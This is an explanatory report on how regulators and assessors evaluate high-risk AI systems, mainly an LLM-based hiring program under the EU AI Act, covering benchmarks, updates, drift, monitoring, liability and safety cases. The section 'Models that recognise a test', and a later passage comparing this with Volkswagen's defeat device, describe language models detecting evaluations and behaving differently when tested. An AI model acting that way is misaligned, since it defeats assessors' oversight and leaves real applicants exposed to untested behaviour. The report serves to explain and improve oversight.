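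Tests of language models often have similar weaknesses. Andrew Bean and colleagues, in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. Roughly half were meant to measure something without a clear or agreed definition, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16% of the 445 used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. A hiring provider might include its supplier's benchmark scores in the file as evidence of accuracy. The scores may indicate how well the model handles language, but an assessor should give them almost no weight when judging how accurately the system selects people for interviews.

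The test conditions also matter. In the facial expression trial, the researchers simulated hijabs, caps and hair by covering parts of the images with simple shapes such as bars and rectangles. Accuracy held up, but a real headscarf frames and shades a face in ways that a rectangle does not.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, shows how simple tests can miss bias in hiring. In such tests, instructing language models to avoid bias seemed to work. When the researchers added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a demand for only the best 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. A provider that had run only the simple tests could have honestly reported that its program was unbiased.

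### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell that they are being tested, which can undermine even a realistic test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether language models could distinguish evaluations from ordinary conversations. The best model performed well above chance, but not as well as people. Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in it. However, when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

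A simple scoring formula cannot detect that it is being tested, but a hiring program built on a large language model might. The model's training data probably included many descriptions of discrimination tests, so it could recognize pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name as such a test. If it treats those pairs with unusual care, testing more of them will only give the assessor a more precise measurement of how it behaves in apparent tests, not of how it treats real applicants.

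The best remedy is to make the test hard to distinguish from ordinary work. The provider can run the program on an employer's real applications while recruiters continue to make the decisions, and have experts judge a random sample afterwards. Article 9(7) allows testing in real-world conditions, but Article 60 generally requires participants' informed consent, and those who agree may not be typical. The provider can also compare the program's scores in the formal test with its scores in daily use. If similar applicants received clearly different scores in the two settings, that would be a warning, whether or not the model had detected the test.

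None of this proves that a model behaves the same way when nobody is checking. It is also unclear how much the problem affects narrow tasks such as ranking CVs, because most of the research concerns general assistants and agents. For now, an assessor can reasonably ask providers of programs built on language models whether they checked if the model behaves differently when it is being tested.

### Telling a weak file from a strong one

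Many of these problems are visible to a careful reader without any technical training. For the hiring program, the differences might be:

| | Weak file | Strong file |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | "8.3%" | Five of 60, with an interval of 3.6% to 18.1% |
| Threshold | No date, or no reason for the number | Set before the first test, with its origin explained |
| Failed tests | None recorded | Logged, with what the provider changed afterwards |
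| Groups | One overall figure, or gaps called "acceptable" | Rates and numbers of people for every group, including the worst |
| "Qualified" | Taken from past hiring decisions | Judged by experts who did not see the scores, with their rate of disagreement |
| Test cases | Invented CVs or public benchmarks | Real applications for the kinds of jobs the program will handle |
| Version | Missing, or older than the one on sale | The version on sale |
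| Limits of the evidence | General warnings | Specific gaps, such as no test on warehouse jobs |

A bad result in the file often suggests that the provider tested the system thoroughly. A provider that tests a complicated program on many groups and finds nothing wrong has either been very lucky or not tested carefully enough. Bad results also help people decide where to use a system. Autischer and colleagues published the 45.6% result for the oldest people, so anyone considering the system for a care home knows not to use it there.

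If time is short, the assessor can pick one important figure and ask for the records behind it: the 60 applications, the experts' judgements and the program's scores. A provider that did the work should be able to produce these quickly, and the assessor can then recount the five rejections. The length of the documentation is a poor guide to the quality of the evidence, since a provider could write at length about all 53 controls in the map by Buscemi and colleagues without including a single error rate.

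## Keeping the assessment valid when the system changes

Even a strong file describes only one version of a system on one date. A year later, the provider of the hiring program may have retrained it, the supplier of its language model may have replaced that model, and the mix of applicants may have changed. The AI Act requires a new assessment after some of these changes. For the others, it relies on expiry dates, monitoring and incident reports.

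### When a change requires a new assessment

Under Article 43(4), in the text published by the European Commission, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only its current deployer will use the new version. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose.

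The European Commission's *Recital 128* page has stricter wording, under which any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system, calls for a new assessment. Recitals help to interpret a law but cannot override it. Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release, if the provider determined those changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Many AI products do not keep learning, and their providers release updates instead. The definition seems to exempt these updates too if they are planned, but Article 43(4) mentions only systems that keep learning.

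Without an agreed limit on errors, it is hard to tell when a change "affects" compliance. Suppose an update raises the hiring program's rate of wrongful rejection in the smaller group from 9% to 9.8%. A provider with a limit of 10% can argue that its program still complies, while one with a limit of 9.5% cannot. The Commission's Blue Guide on product law has a more useful test. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) reduces it to a rule of thumb that a change is substantial if the first risk assessment did not cover it and it adds a danger or worsens an existing one, so that the product needs extra safeguards. Under that rule, the rise to 9.8% could count, but removing a penalty for career breaks probably would not.

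The provider does not have to repeat tests that the change does not affect. For the hiring program, the new assessment again uses internal control, so the provider itself decides whether its change is substantial and then assesses the changed system.

### Four changes

The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification when Schnurr's paper appeared in June 2026. Providers therefore have to decide for themselves whether a particular change meets the definition.

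Suppose the provider retrains the program on the past year's applications. The rate of wrongful rejections falls from 4% to 3% in the larger group but rises from 9% to 11% in the smaller one. The total drops from 1,500 people to 1,380, but the smaller group's rate now exceeds the provider's own limit of 10%, so the provider should not release the program as a routine update. If the provider had planned the retraining in the original file and both rates had stayed within the file's limits, no new assessment would be necessary. If the file never mentioned retraining but the rates barely moved, it seems the provider can go ahead under the definition but not under the recital.

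Small updates can also add up. If each one raises the smaller group's rate by half a percentage point, ten updates raise it from 9% to 14%, and the employer wrongly rejects another 300 people a year. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, but worries about the extra work and wants routine updates to remain exempt. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Comparing every update with the version originally assessed, as well as with the previous one, would be a fairly easy safeguard.

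When a supplier replaces the underlying general-purpose model, the provider should normally treat this as substantial unless it has planned for the change. The model affects how the program reads every CV, so the old error rates may no longer apply. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou showed how much a model can change under the same name. They asked two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the newer version was less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task, so a provider cannot assume an update will make its product either better or worse.

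A plan that allows the supplier to update the model without setting limits should not qualify for the exemption. The provider could instead fix the model version in its contract, require notice of any replacement and repeat its tests before switching. If the supplier switches models without notice, it is less clear who has modified the system. A literal reading of the Act could make the supplier the provider of a hiring program it doesn't know about. It makes more sense to hold the company that built the hiring program responsible, since it chose to use a model that someone else can change.

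Adding a tool to an agent requires a new assessment if the tool gives the agent information or powers that nobody assessed. If the hiring program can now search the web for applicants, it could confuse two people with the same name or find out about someone's religion. Adding web search is a substantial modification unless the original assessment covered it. Adding a tool that only books interviews after a recruiter has chosen the candidates probably isn't.

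The Act does not make clear how to treat a change to a general-purpose agent that was never high-risk, because no earlier assessment exists to compare the change with. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification extend to agents, but the guidelines do not settle who is responsible if the agent itself starts ranking applicants as one step in a larger task.

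Schnurr illustrates a deployer's new use with a retailer that buys a program assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose which employees to promote and gives it their performance reviews and attendance records. This is a substantial modification because the program has a new purpose and uses data nobody tested it on.

The case is harder if the retailer uses the program for all its vacancies, including those for accountants. The use is still recruitment, but the assessment covered only shop jobs, so the better answer is that the purpose has changed. Unfortunately, this answer favours a provider that describes the program's purpose vaguely as "ranking job applicants", unless someone insists on seeing tests for every kind of job. Moving the cut-off is different if the provider supplied a setting for it, because the provider foresaw that employers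 would use the setting and should have tested its whole range.

Changing one system can affect another that has not itself been changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one program to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to warn of deterioration afterwards. The second program relaxes its alarm threshold for patients whom the first rates as low-risk. If the first program's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, the second program may start to miss patients in danger. Neither program has undergone a substantial modification, and Article 43(4) does not specify who should reassess the combination.

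The rules can discourage improvements. A hiring program released before December 2027 stays exempt until its design changes significantly, so a provider that stops it from marking down applicants for career breaks risks losing the exemption. The European Union did not define "significant" in the Omnibus or specify whether retraining counts as a design change.

### Who becomes the provider

The retailer becomes the program's provider by using it for promotions. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the same happens to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or gives another system a high-risk purpose. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system, and the retailer has to document, assess and monitor a program it did not build.

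Under the amended article, the original provider must give the retailer documentation, a warning of known failures and access for testing. For the hiring program, this should include the error rates for each group and permission to run the program on employee records. The original provider may still protect its trade secrets, so the two companies will probably argue about the training data.

The exception described earlier, for providers that have clearly ruled out turning their system into a high-risk one, mainly helps companies that sell general-purpose assistants. It should not help the seller of a hiring program, which was high-risk from the start. Schnurr points out, however, that Article 25(4) has no such exception. It requires anyone who supplies a model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access needed. Breaches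 of these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It is unclear how the exception fits with Article 25(4).

The Act does not appear to require the retailer to tell the original provider about the modification, so the original provider may learn of it only when the retailer asks for the documents.

### Fixing the limits beforehand

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for planned changes to medical devices. Under a law from December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. The agency's guidance on AI devices, completed in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The right-hand column applies them to the hiring program, which the FDA does not regulate.

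| Part | What it contains | For the hiring program |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make | Yearly retraining on applications for the same kinds of job |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will manage data, retrain, test and release each update, with criteria it must meet | Test both versions on the same applications; release the new one only if no group's rate exceeds 10% |
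| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks | What to do if retraining helps one group and harms the other |

If an update fails the criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. In the FDA's example, a plan can cover retraining patient-monitoring software to produce fewer false alarms, but the manufacturer needs a new authorisation to claim that the software can predict a patient's deterioration.

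Testing both versions of the hiring program on the same applications also saves work, because experts can find out whether the new version is worse by judging only the applications on which the versions disagree.

The FDA reviews the plan, which is the main difference from the EU's approach to hiring programs. In the EU, the provider of a hiring program writes its own plan without such a review, and the broader it makes the plan, the fewer new assessments it will need.

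There is little public evidence on how well the American plans work. The FDA authorised an early one in 2020, for software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, but most AI devices on the American market have no plan. The FDA's public summaries describe the changes a plan allows but do not track which updates manufacturers made or rejected, so outsiders cannot compare devices with and without plans.

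### When the system stays the same

A system's performance can get worse even if nobody changes the system. A well-known warning about performance after release concerns a program from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports a test of the program on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. When a patient who developed sepsis was compared with one who did not, the program gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and guessing would achieve 50%. At the alert threshold the researchers tested, the program missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

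This does not prove that the program had deteriorated. It may never have worked as well in Michigan as where Epic tested it, and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the program before using it. In later work in Michigan, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues found that the program did about as well as chance when they counted only scores from before doctors began to act on a suspicion of sepsis. Some of its apparent skill probably came from the doctors' own decisions, such as ordering a blood test.

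Wong and colleagues also found that, across 24 American hospitals, the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21% in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Some of these alerts may have been correct, since COVID-19 patients were often gravely ill, but nurses and doctors had far more alerts to handle. The hospital in Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020.

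American veterans' hospitals provide clearer evidence of slow drift. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Sharon Davis and colleagues built models from 2003 data and tested them on patients from the following nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but increasingly overestimated that risk. Similar drift in a hiring program could push more of the qualified applicants below a fixed cut-off without changing the ranking, so a provider that monitored only the ranking would miss it.

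Drift seems to be common. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Daniel Vela and colleagues trained four kinds of model on 32 datasets from areas such as healthcare, transport and finance, then left the models unchanged. Performance declined over time in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. That percentage includes small declines, so it does not show how many products would become unsafe.

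A change in the patients or applicants does not trigger Article 43(4), because it is not a change to the system. The provider must still correct or withdraw a system that it has reason to think no longer complies, but it can do so only after it notices the problem.

### Certificates, monitoring and incident reports

According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, certificates from notified bodies last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the uses in Annex III, and a notified body can renew them after a reassessment. It can also suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate early if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not fix the problem in time. Because a system's performance can change within weeks, the periodic audits described earlier matter more than the expiry date. The hiring program has no certificate, and its provider's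 declaration has no expiry date.

The provider must therefore find most of the problems itself, through the monitoring that Article 72 requires. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so an assessor can check before release whether the provider will collect the right data. The Commission's guidance on these plans is due only three months before the rules for hiring programs apply.

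To collect the right data, experts have to judge a sample of rejected applications. Even then, the provider would need about 3,500 qualified applicants from the smaller group before a change, and as many after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 9% to 11%. For one employer, that is seven months of applications before the change and another seven after.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

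- two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious incidents

The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. If the system keeps learning, the provider should save a copy of the version involved, because the system might change during the investigation.

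The Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, a deployer that cannot reach the provider within 24 hours takes on the provider's reporting duties. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, the AI Act would require companies to report only violations of fundamental rights. Under the Omnibus, a company that built both the hiring program and its underlying model reports to the AI Office instead of the national authorities.

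Incident reports work best for sudden, visible harm. Unlawful discrimination by the hiring program could qualify as a serious incident, but an error rate that rises gradually from 9% to 14% involves no single event to report, and the rejected applicants do not know that the program made a mistake. American experience with medical devices suggests that companies report few problems of this kind. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) found fewer than 1,000 reports on more than 800 AI devices over about 13 years, nearly all about a handful of products. The other devices may have been safe, but the reports alone cannot show that, because a hospital has to notice a wrong prediction before anyone can report it.

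## Reviewing a system by its outcomes

Monitoring and incident reports cover a system's results only after it has passed its assessment. A regulator could instead base the requirement itself on results. For hiring programs, it could set a maximum rate of wrongful rejection, measure that rate at real employers and let providers decide how to stay below it. Good paperwork would then not be enough for a bad program to pass. Regulators of buildings, engines and food have tried rules of this kind, with mixed success.

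### Means, results and management

A regulator can intervene when a company plans its work, when it carries the work out, or when the results appear. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, derive three types of rule from this:

- Technology-based rules prescribe the means. For example, a provider must remove names from CVs before its program scores them.
- Performance-based rules require a result. The program may wrongly reject at most 5% of qualified applicants in any group.
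- Management-based rules require a process. The provider must look for ways in which the program could treat applicants unfairly, plan how to prevent them and check whether the plan works.

The best choice depends on how cheaply the government can measure results and how much the companies have in common:

| | Companies are alike and their technology is stable | Companies differ or their technology keeps changing |
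|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to measure | Prescribe the means or require a result | Require a result |
| Results are costly to measure | Prescribe the means | Require a management process |

Requiring a particular method works only if it suits every company and will still suit them in a few years. Requiring a result lets each company find its own cheapest method, but the government then has to measure the result or something closely correlated with it. If the government can neither prescribe a suitable method nor make such a measurement, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for making companies manage the risk themselves, because they know their own operations best.

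High-risk AI mostly belongs in the bottom right of the table. Hiring programs, lift doors and X-ray software have little in common, the technology changes every few months, and many of the harms are hard to measure. On this theory, the EU was right to build the AI Act around risk management (Article 9) and quality management (Article 17). The logging duty in Article 12 prescribes a means. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) defines a performance-based rule as one with a threshold and a way of verifying that a company has met it. Article 15, on accuracy, resembles such a rule but has neither a threshold nor a way of verifying compliance.

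Management-based rules work best when companies discover that safety is also profitable. If the hiring program penalises applicants for career breaks, for example, removing the penalty costs little and gives employers better candidates, so a duty to investigate is enough. But if the only remedy is for recruiters to read another 10,000 applications, the employer may prefer to do nothing. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the regulator may then have to require companies to carry out their plans as well as write them.

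American meat inspection combines a management process with a required result. Since the late 1990s, meat plants have had to identify where contamination could occur, set their own limits at those points and monitor them. As May describes the system, government inspectors also take samples and test them for Salmonella against an enforceable standard. The plants themselves test for E. coli, and the government's criteria for those tests are not enforceable because the scientific basis for a standard was missing. Inspectors failed to act against one beef plant that had repeated problems from January 2001 until the summer of 2002, when its owner recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an E. coli outbreak.

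The AI Act currently resembles the E. coli rules, because it requires tests but sets no limit for the results.

### How rules about results fail

Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* explains that New Zealand adopted performance-based building rules to encourage innovation and efficiency. From January 1993, builders could use any materials and methods that met the objectives of a new code. Many chose cheaper wall panels and synthetic stucco, and moisture got into the buildings. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* puts the number of leaky and mouldy buildings at up to nearly 90,000. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimate of $11.3 billion for the financial liability.

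May lists several causes that official inquiries found. The code had no objective about providing shelter and little detail on keeping water out. Owners could have either the local authority or a private firm certify a building, and the law did not require inspections during construction. Neither the authorities nor the private certifiers could judge how the new walls would perform. Developers could choose both where to build and who would certify the result, which led to a race to the bottom.

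May does not conclude that performance-based rules caused the leaks. Similar walls leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the rules were more prescriptive. But Vancouver suspended the use of these walls until Canada had updated its code, whereas New Zealand let the problem grow into a crisis. The inquiries recommended keeping the performance-based approach. New Zealand lacked anyone able to measure the results early. The same problem is worse with hiring software, because a rejected applicant sees no sign of a fault like the mould a homeowner eventually notices.

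Measuring results also has limits. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, considers the case for performance-based rules largely theoretical and collects examples of their failures. Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years with software that recognised the laboratory test and cut emissions only then. Regulators could have anticipated this from an earlier case. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, makers of heavy diesel engines agreed to pay $83 million after the government sued them in 1998 for failing to reduce emissions. Their engines allegedly passed the test and then switched to a dirtier setting on the road. A hiring program built on a language model that recognises tests could also behave differently when tested, even if nobody intended it to.

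A company can also meet a target honestly and do harm elsewhere. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) reports that the first child-resistant medicine bottles were so hard to open that frustrated adults left them open, which put children at greater risk. American regulators originally tested air bags with dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed turned out to endanger children and smaller adults. If a regulator limited only wrongful rejections, the provider of a hiring system could comply by passing nearly everyone, and recruiters would skim the applications because there were too many to read. The regulator would also need to limit how many unqualified applicants pass.

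### Driverless cars and human drivers

Automated driving is the most favourable case for outcome-based review, because people already do the same task and the police record many of their failures. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

Deaths are the most important outcome and the hardest to use. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no more deadly than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the reasoning behind the rule of three:

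−ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need over twelve years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, the engineer Philip Koopman estimated that Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average driver. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 rides a week, and it has since grown so fast that the estimate is out of date. Its total distance rose from the 96 million miles cited in CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) to 271 million by June 2026. But the estimate assumed no deaths, and in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco caused a fatal pile-up that included an empty,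 stationary Waymo car. Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, so this one is included, and a single fatal crash raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Waymo therefore does not report deaths separately and compares more frequent outcomes. The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund.

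| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless distance | 271.3 million miles | About 50 million miles |
| Baseline | Human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for where Waymo drives most | Human drivers in the same places and years |
| All crashes that people would typically report to the police | Not among its main results | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
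| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer | Not given |

The agreement on injuries is reassuring because the company and the insurers' researchers counted differently. People leave many crashes unreported, while companies must report even small ones, so both had to correct for the difference. IIHS reviewed 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them. Waymo assumes that the police never hear of 32% of human drivers' injury crashes and raises the human rate accordingly. Without that adjustment, its estimated reduction would still be large, at about 74% instead of 82%.

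Results for single cities are less certain. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where it had little data. Waymo's comparison also leaves out motorways, and none of its cities gets much snow. It combines all the software versions Waymo has used, so years of good driving could obscure the effect of a bad recent update. For serious injuries, Waymo relies on police reports and lists a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get one in time.

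The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans reported in 2026 that Waymo's rate of crashes with death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes disputes this, noting that one incident makes up a third of the statistical case. If that means three crashes in total, ride-hail drivers would have had two over the same distance, and a fleet expected to have two crashes would have three or more about a third of the time by chance. Professional drivers are a sensible comparison group, but this comparison shows very little.

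Nobody has good data on the "careful and competent" drivers in the British Act. Crash records often show who was drunk, but not how many miles sober people drove, so Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. Waymo's cars had three serious crashes over a distance in which the average driver would have had about 58. If careful drivers had only half as many as the average, they would have had about 29, still many more than Waymo.

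*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, by the journalist David Zipper (2026), is right about deaths. On injuries, there is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver in the cities where it operates. We can't judge its competitors the same way, because American law requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for a comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, another operator, but could not calculate a crash rate.

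### Hiring, credit and medicine

Other uses of AI have no equivalent of police records and mileage statistics, so a regulator would have to create them:

| | Hiring | Credit | Medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Qualified applicants rejected, by group | Reliable borrowers refused, and loans that people cannot repay | Illnesses missed, and false alarms |
| Baseline | Recruiters judging the same applications | The lender's previous method | Doctors working without the program |
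| Who has the data | The employer | The lender, but only for people who got a loan | Hospitals and disease registers |
| Time until the result is known | Weeks, if experts review rejections | A year or more | Days to years |

Hiring errors are frequent enough to measure quickly. Suppose recruiters wrongly reject 6% of qualified applicants in the smaller group and the program wrongly rejects 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, experts would need to judge about 1,200 qualified applicants screened by recruiters and as many screened by the program. The smaller group supplies that many in less than three months. During that time the program would wrongly reject about 110 of them, roughly 36 more than recruiters would have. Waiting for someone to notice and complain could take years and deprive far more people of an interview. The main obstacle is that employers hold the applications,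 have no duty to pay experts to review the rejected ones, and might learn something a court could use against them.

Lenders find out when a borrower fails to repay, but never whether someone they refused would have repaid. To learn this, a lender would have to give loans to a random sample of the people its program rejects. If it lent €3,000 each to 100 of them and 40 repaid nothing, the experiment would cost €120,000 and leave 40 people with debts they could not pay. The lender would also learn that 60 of every 100 people its program rejected were good borrowers. A regulator could reasonably ask for such an experiment with small loans, but hardly with mortgages.

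Medicine has the best methods for reviewing outcomes because doctors already run controlled trials. In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. Over the next two years, the researchers counted the cancers that came to light between screenings, a sign that screening had missed them. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the AI-supported screening was at least as good. A trial like this shows whether patients do better or worse with the program than without it, which is what an assessor cares about most. But the results apply to one program used in one way, and the provider may be selling a different version by the time they arrive.

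### Liability

Courts also judge systems by their outcomes, but only after somebody has suffered harm. In principle, a company that must pay for the damage it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the damage it would prevent, and no official has to tell the company which ones to take.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects, even if they were not negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, so a provider that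 ignores the AI Act makes claims against it easier to win.

A CE mark does not protect a manufacturer from a liability claim over a defective product. The manufacturer can escape liability if a legal requirement itself caused the defect, but harmonised standards are voluntary, so following one does not provide this defence. A gas appliance can pass every assessment and still be defective if its program fills a kitchen with carbon monoxide. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to look for dangers that the standard has missed.

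Job applicants gain almost nothing from the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not discrimination or the loss of a job interview as such. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make other claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Rejected applicants must rely mainly on discrimination law, which shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the applicant has found facts that suggest discrimination. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired somebody else, although refusing to give any information could count against the employer.

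American applicants may have better prospects because they can sue together. Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's screening software rejected him more than 100 times, and he sued Workday itself. In May 2025 a federal court in California let his age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

Liability also fails if the company cannot pay. In New Zealand, several large building firms went into receivership because of the expected cost of repairing leaky buildings, and insurers stopped covering certifiers. Owners sued local councils instead, so taxpayers paid for part of the damage. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* adds that insurance and the courts had limited ability to identify and price the main causes of the leaks. Coglianese and Lazer also consider liability alone sometimes inadequate. Liability should work better for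 a faulty gas appliance than for a hiring program, since an explosion has an obvious victim and investigators can usually find the cause.

### Rare and irreversible harms

Defenders of outcome-based review can fairly argue that only outcomes show whether the other safeguards work. A provider with an excellent risk file may still have overlooked the most important danger. Regulators can also learn from less severe events before the worst happens. Serious injuries give some indication of how often deaths will follow, and American nuclear regulators track unplanned reactor shutdowns and safety system failures so that they can act before an accident. Developers can also simulate past disasters. Waymo did this with fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

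Waiting for certainty also harms people. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing self-driving cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting until they were much safer. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Bruce Schneier quotes a critic who replies that a drug company could not skip the rules for trials by arguing that cancer patients would die anyway. The critic has a point about consent, since pedestrians never agreed to take part. But drug trials also rely on outcomes, starting with small groups and stopping early if patients do badly. A regulator could impose similar conditions on a fleet of cars.

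Outcomes can reveal a terrible system much sooner than they can confirm a good one. At the average American death rate, there would have been about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. If its cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, there would have been about 30, and the problem would be obvious. The absence of that many deaths is useful evidence against the worst possibilities, but the only way to get it was to put the cars on the road and count the deaths. This is acceptable only if there are good reasons beforehand to expect few deaths.

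The calculation also assumes that past miles of driving are a guide to future ones. People make mistakes separately, but every car in a fleet may run the same software, so many cars can fail at once. When a power cut switched off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions across the city and blocked traffic. This was hard to predict from millions of miles driven with working traffic lights. A faulty update or a cyberattack could cause much worse harm in an afternoon.

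Some safeguards, such as emergency planning, are hard to judge from results because a plant may never need them. Nuclear regulators therefore do not rely on indicators alone. May reports that they spent about 5,000 hours a year on basic inspections at a typical plant with two reactors. Even so, 60% of the staff who answered a survey thought that the move towards risk-based oversight would reduce safety margins.

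Outcome-based review therefore suits the hiring program better than it suits a system that could kill many people at once. The program makes hundreds of similar errors a year, an employer can invite wrongly rejected applicants to a later interview, and a regulator can tighten the limit as evidence accumulates. If the first failure could be catastrophic, the developer has to explain convincingly before release why it will not happen, as international rules for automated driving require.

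## Reviewing a system by an argued case

Even without a standard to check against, a developer can argue that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, and a reviewer can try to refute the argument. Engineers call the written argument and its evidence a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, and Britain extended them to offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people.

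### What goes into a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) repeats the usual definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Safety cases differ from most product assessments in being specific to an application and environment. A conformity assessment of the hiring program gives the same result for every employer that buys it, but a safety case for an employer whose recruiters read the applications below the cut-off would not hold for one whose recruiters never do.

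*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and Britain's AI Safety Institute, applies the method to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. In the template, a developer argues that its model is not good enough at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. The developer first describes how an attack could cause serious harm, then chooses test tasks that need the same skills, decides which tools and how much time the model gets, and runs the tests. An invented case for an attack on a hospital could look like this:

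| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that is either true or false | This model gives people without hacking skills no realistic chance of shutting down a hospital's computers |
| Context | The conditions under which the claim holds | This version, available only as an online coding assistant, for the next six months |
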